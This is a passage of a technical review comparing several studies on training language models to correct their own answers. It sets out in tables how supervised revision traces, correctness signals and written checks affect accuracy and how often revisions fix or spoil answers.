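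The way Qu and colleagues built the self-generated traces may help explain this. According to their formula, the model samples the 16 candidates without seeing the attempt that the best candidate will follow. Pair-SFT traces have the same weakness. For the other version, the researchers describe showing the stronger model the previous answer. They ran only one round with self-generated data and expect more rounds to help.

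Fine-tuning Llama2 on a stronger model's correct answers, presented as ordinary single attempts, improved it by only 6.6 points over five attempts. Adding the failed attempts to the input helped.

Those failed attempts could also come from another model, which is evidence against the idea that a model can learn only from its own errors. After one round of training on data built from the weaker Llama2's attempts, Mistral improved from 38.2% to 62.7% over five attempts, better than the 35.3% to 59.2% it achieved with its own. Llama2 gained 18.1 points with Mistral's attempts and 15.1 with its own, although its final accuracy was lower with Mistral's (45.2% against 50.7%).

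Qu and colleagues also compared two kinds of correct-to-correct trace, a distinction Kumar and colleagues left open. They added one more turn to the successful traces used to train Llama2 and filled it with either a copy of the correct answer or a different correct answer.

| Added turn | First attempt | Five successive attempts | Gain | Right answers spoiled at first revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
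| None | 35.6% | 50.7% | +15.1 | 12.3% |
| Copy of the right answer | 34.2% | 46.2% | +12.0 | 6.3% |
| Different right answer | 33.1% | 51.1% | +18.0 | 9.8% |

Training on copied right answers did the most to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones at the first revision, but it also reduced the gain. Similarly, correct-to-correct traces made Gemini break fewer right answers and fix fewer wrong ones. Training on different right answers helped the model keep right answers somewhat, without reducing the gain. A model can therefore learn from a trace to keep a correct result without learning to copy text. The final accuracies of 50.7% and 51.1% are too close to show that adding a different right answer is better than adding nothing.

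The skill may depend on the format of the training data. With a Self-Refine prompt instead, the trained Llama2's score fell from 37.3% to 33.3% over three attempts.

### Telling the model whether it was right

He et al. used much the same source of errors as STaR on revisions but changed the instruction. They sampled one answer to each of 10,000 problems, and about half of the answers were right. They then sampled three revisions of each answer. They followed each wrong answer with an instruction stating that the response was not correct and that the model would start over, and each right answer with a request to rephrase it. They kept only the revisions that ended in the right answer, which left about 6,000 traces.

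With this instruction, the model doesn't have to judge its own answer. The words "not correct" appear only after wrong answers, so training on rephrasings can teach the model to keep right answers without discouraging it from changing wrong ones, whatever the mixture of traces.

Being told whether its answer was right did little to help the model find a better one. Before training, this information improved Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam by only 1.1 points. The model could have done better, since it solved 76.7% of these problems at least once in eight fresh tries, compared with 59.6% on an average try. After training on the traces, the gain from revision rose to 5.0 points.

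He and colleagues also trained a model with each of their two loss terms alone. The revision term covers only the revised answer, and the generation term covers the whole sequence. The last column below shows average accuracy over eight mathematics and programming benchmarks, where the model writes a single response and gets no outcome signal.

| Training | AIME first attempt | AIME revision | Gain | Average of eight benchmarks |
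|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 60.7% | +1.1 | 49.8% |
| Generation term only | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | 56.4% |
| Revision term only | 62.1% | 66.7% | +4.6 | 52.2% |
| Both | 66.7% | 71.7% | +5.0 | 57.6% |

The revision term accounts for most of the gain from revising, and the generation term for most of the improvement in ordinary answers. The AIME gains are uncertain because the exam has only 30 problems. The 1,000 test cases must therefore repeat them, and five points equals one and a half problems.

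The generation term is also relevant to intrinsic self-correction because it trains the model to write a failed attempt, reject it and start over within one response. At test time nobody tells the model that it has failed, so it has to decide when to write the rejection. Rejection phrases became more common during training, and responses to AIME problems grew from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500. Training with both terms raised average accuracy by 7.8 points, but fine-tuning only on correct solutions, without revisions, raised it by 4.5. He and colleagues don't report how many answers the model fixed within a response, so better first solutions and longer reasoning may explain part of the remaining 3.3 points.

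A second phase then used the trained reviser as a teacher for the model's first answers. It roughly halved the length of responses and left the gain from revision about the same, at 5.3 points. The second phase without the first didn't improve revision at all, so the model learned the skill from the supervised traces.

Checking the revisions also mattered. In a separate test on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.0% of problems after training on verified revisions and 52.9% after training on unverified ones. It solved 55.2% after training on its own verified first attempts.

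The traces came from the model before training, so they had the same potential for distribution shift as the first round of STaR. That makes the outcome signal the most obvious difference from the failed experiments, but the model was also newer and the loss had an extra term. He et al. did not train on the same traces with a neutral instruction, which would have isolated the effect of the signal.

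### Written checks between attempts

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the model to judge its own attempts. Each training trace alternated between attempts and written checks, and ended when an answer passed a check. The wrong attempts were the model's own, sampled before training. GPT-4 models wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any with a wrong verdict. Harder problems got longer traces, with up to four attempts. The loss covered the checks and the final answer but masked the wrong attempts.

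Ma and colleagues used 3,111 traces in the supervised stage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and somewhat more for two other models, then applied reinforcement learning on about 10,000 problems. The table shows final accuracy on MATH500, in per cent. The last column shows a control in which they fine-tuned on the same number of long solutions written by a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview.

| Model | Before training | Supervised stage | After reinforcement learning | Control |
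|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 81.6 | 84.4 | 80.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.2 | 61.2 | 64.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 48.0 | 49.6 | 55.0 | 51.4 |

Almost none of Qwen2.5-Math's 30.6-point rise in the supervised stage can be due to revision. Ma and colleagues also report what fraction of wrong first answers each model fixed and what fraction of right ones it spoiled. The rates in the next table match whole numbers of problems out of 500, so the counts can be recovered. Final scores computed from these counts are within two problems of the published ones. Process rewards score every attempt and every check, while outcome rewards score only the last answer.

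| Model and stage | Right at first attempt | Fixed | Spoiled | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, supervised | 408 | 6 | 8 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, outcome rewards | 412 | 12 | 4 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, supervised | 285 | 43 | 24 | +3.8 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, process rewards | 297 | 45 | 16 | +5.8 |

After the supervised stage, Qwen2.5-Math got 81.6% right on its first attempt and gained nothing from revising. Its low starting score probably understated its ability because it had not been through instruction training, and the control raised that score almost as much as the supervised stage did. Reinforcement learning then added 2.8 points, 2.0 of them from revision. Revision fixed 12 wrong answers and made 4 correct ones wrong, which suggests that it helped, but the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.08 by the sign test).

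Qwen2-7B-Instruct is a better example of supervised success. After the supervised stage, it fixed 43 answers and spoiled 24, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.03). Revision accounted for roughly four of the ten points the model gained in that stage. The model received no outside signal at test time, so this is intrinsic self-correction learned by SFT, though with the help of checks written by stronger models.

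The checks were moderately accurate. Qwen2.5-Math rejected 68% of its wrong first answers (about 63 of 92) and 17% of its right ones, but it fixed only 6 of the wrong answers, or about one in ten of those it rejected. Qwen2-7B-Instruct rejected about 151 of its 215 wrong answers and fixed 43, or more than a quarter of those it rejected. Supervised training had taught both models to act on suspected errors, and the harder part was finding a better answer. Llama shows a similar pattern. After the supervised stage, it averaged three to five attempts per problem, even on the easiest ones, but its accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

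Ma and colleagues used checks that test an answer in a new way, such as by substituting it back into the problem. They also tried checks that solve the problem again. With the second kind, Qwen2.5-Math accepted more of its right answers (91%) but caught fewer of its wrong ones (57%). Ma and colleagues suggest that the first solution influences the second too strongly, which fits models' tendency to repeat their own mistakes.

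### The four experiments compared

| Study | Source of errors | Signal at revision | Supervised training | What the main gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Planted by a program | None; the model decides when to go back | 39 to 52 billion tokens | Final accuracy |
| Qu and colleagues | Current model, renewed each round | Same prompt for right and wrong answers | One or two rounds, with one series of attempts per problem | Vote over five attempts, minus first attempt |
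| He and colleagues | Model before training | Whether the answer was right | About 6,000 traces | Final accuracy; revision over first attempt on AIME |
| Ma and colleagues | Model before training | The model's own written check | 3,111 to 4,614 traces | Final accuracy; fixes and damage reported separately |

Only RISE collected new errors during training, and even in RISE, using another model's attempts worked about as well. The other three still improved their models, though distribution shift may have limited the gains.

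The supervision in all four studies contained information that the Gemini traces lacked. Ye and colleagues' program could always determine which steps were possible. RISE worked well only with answers from a stronger model. He and colleagues told the model whether its answer was right, and Ma and colleagues supplied accurate written checks. In the Gemini experiments, the answer key only helped to select traces. The model had to learn from finished examples both when to change an answer and how.

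Ye and colleagues' full fine-tuning used roughly 600 times as many tokens as one pass over He and colleagues' traces, so the small LoRA gains don't rule out success with a few thousand examples on a model that already has some ability to correct itself. Modern pretraining text may well contain examples of self-correction, whereas Ye and colleagues' starting model had not been trained on any.

None of the four shows that a model trained only on its own text, with no outcome signal at test time, does better by revising than by answering again. RISE with self-generated data comes closest, but five fresh answers beat five successive attempts for both models.
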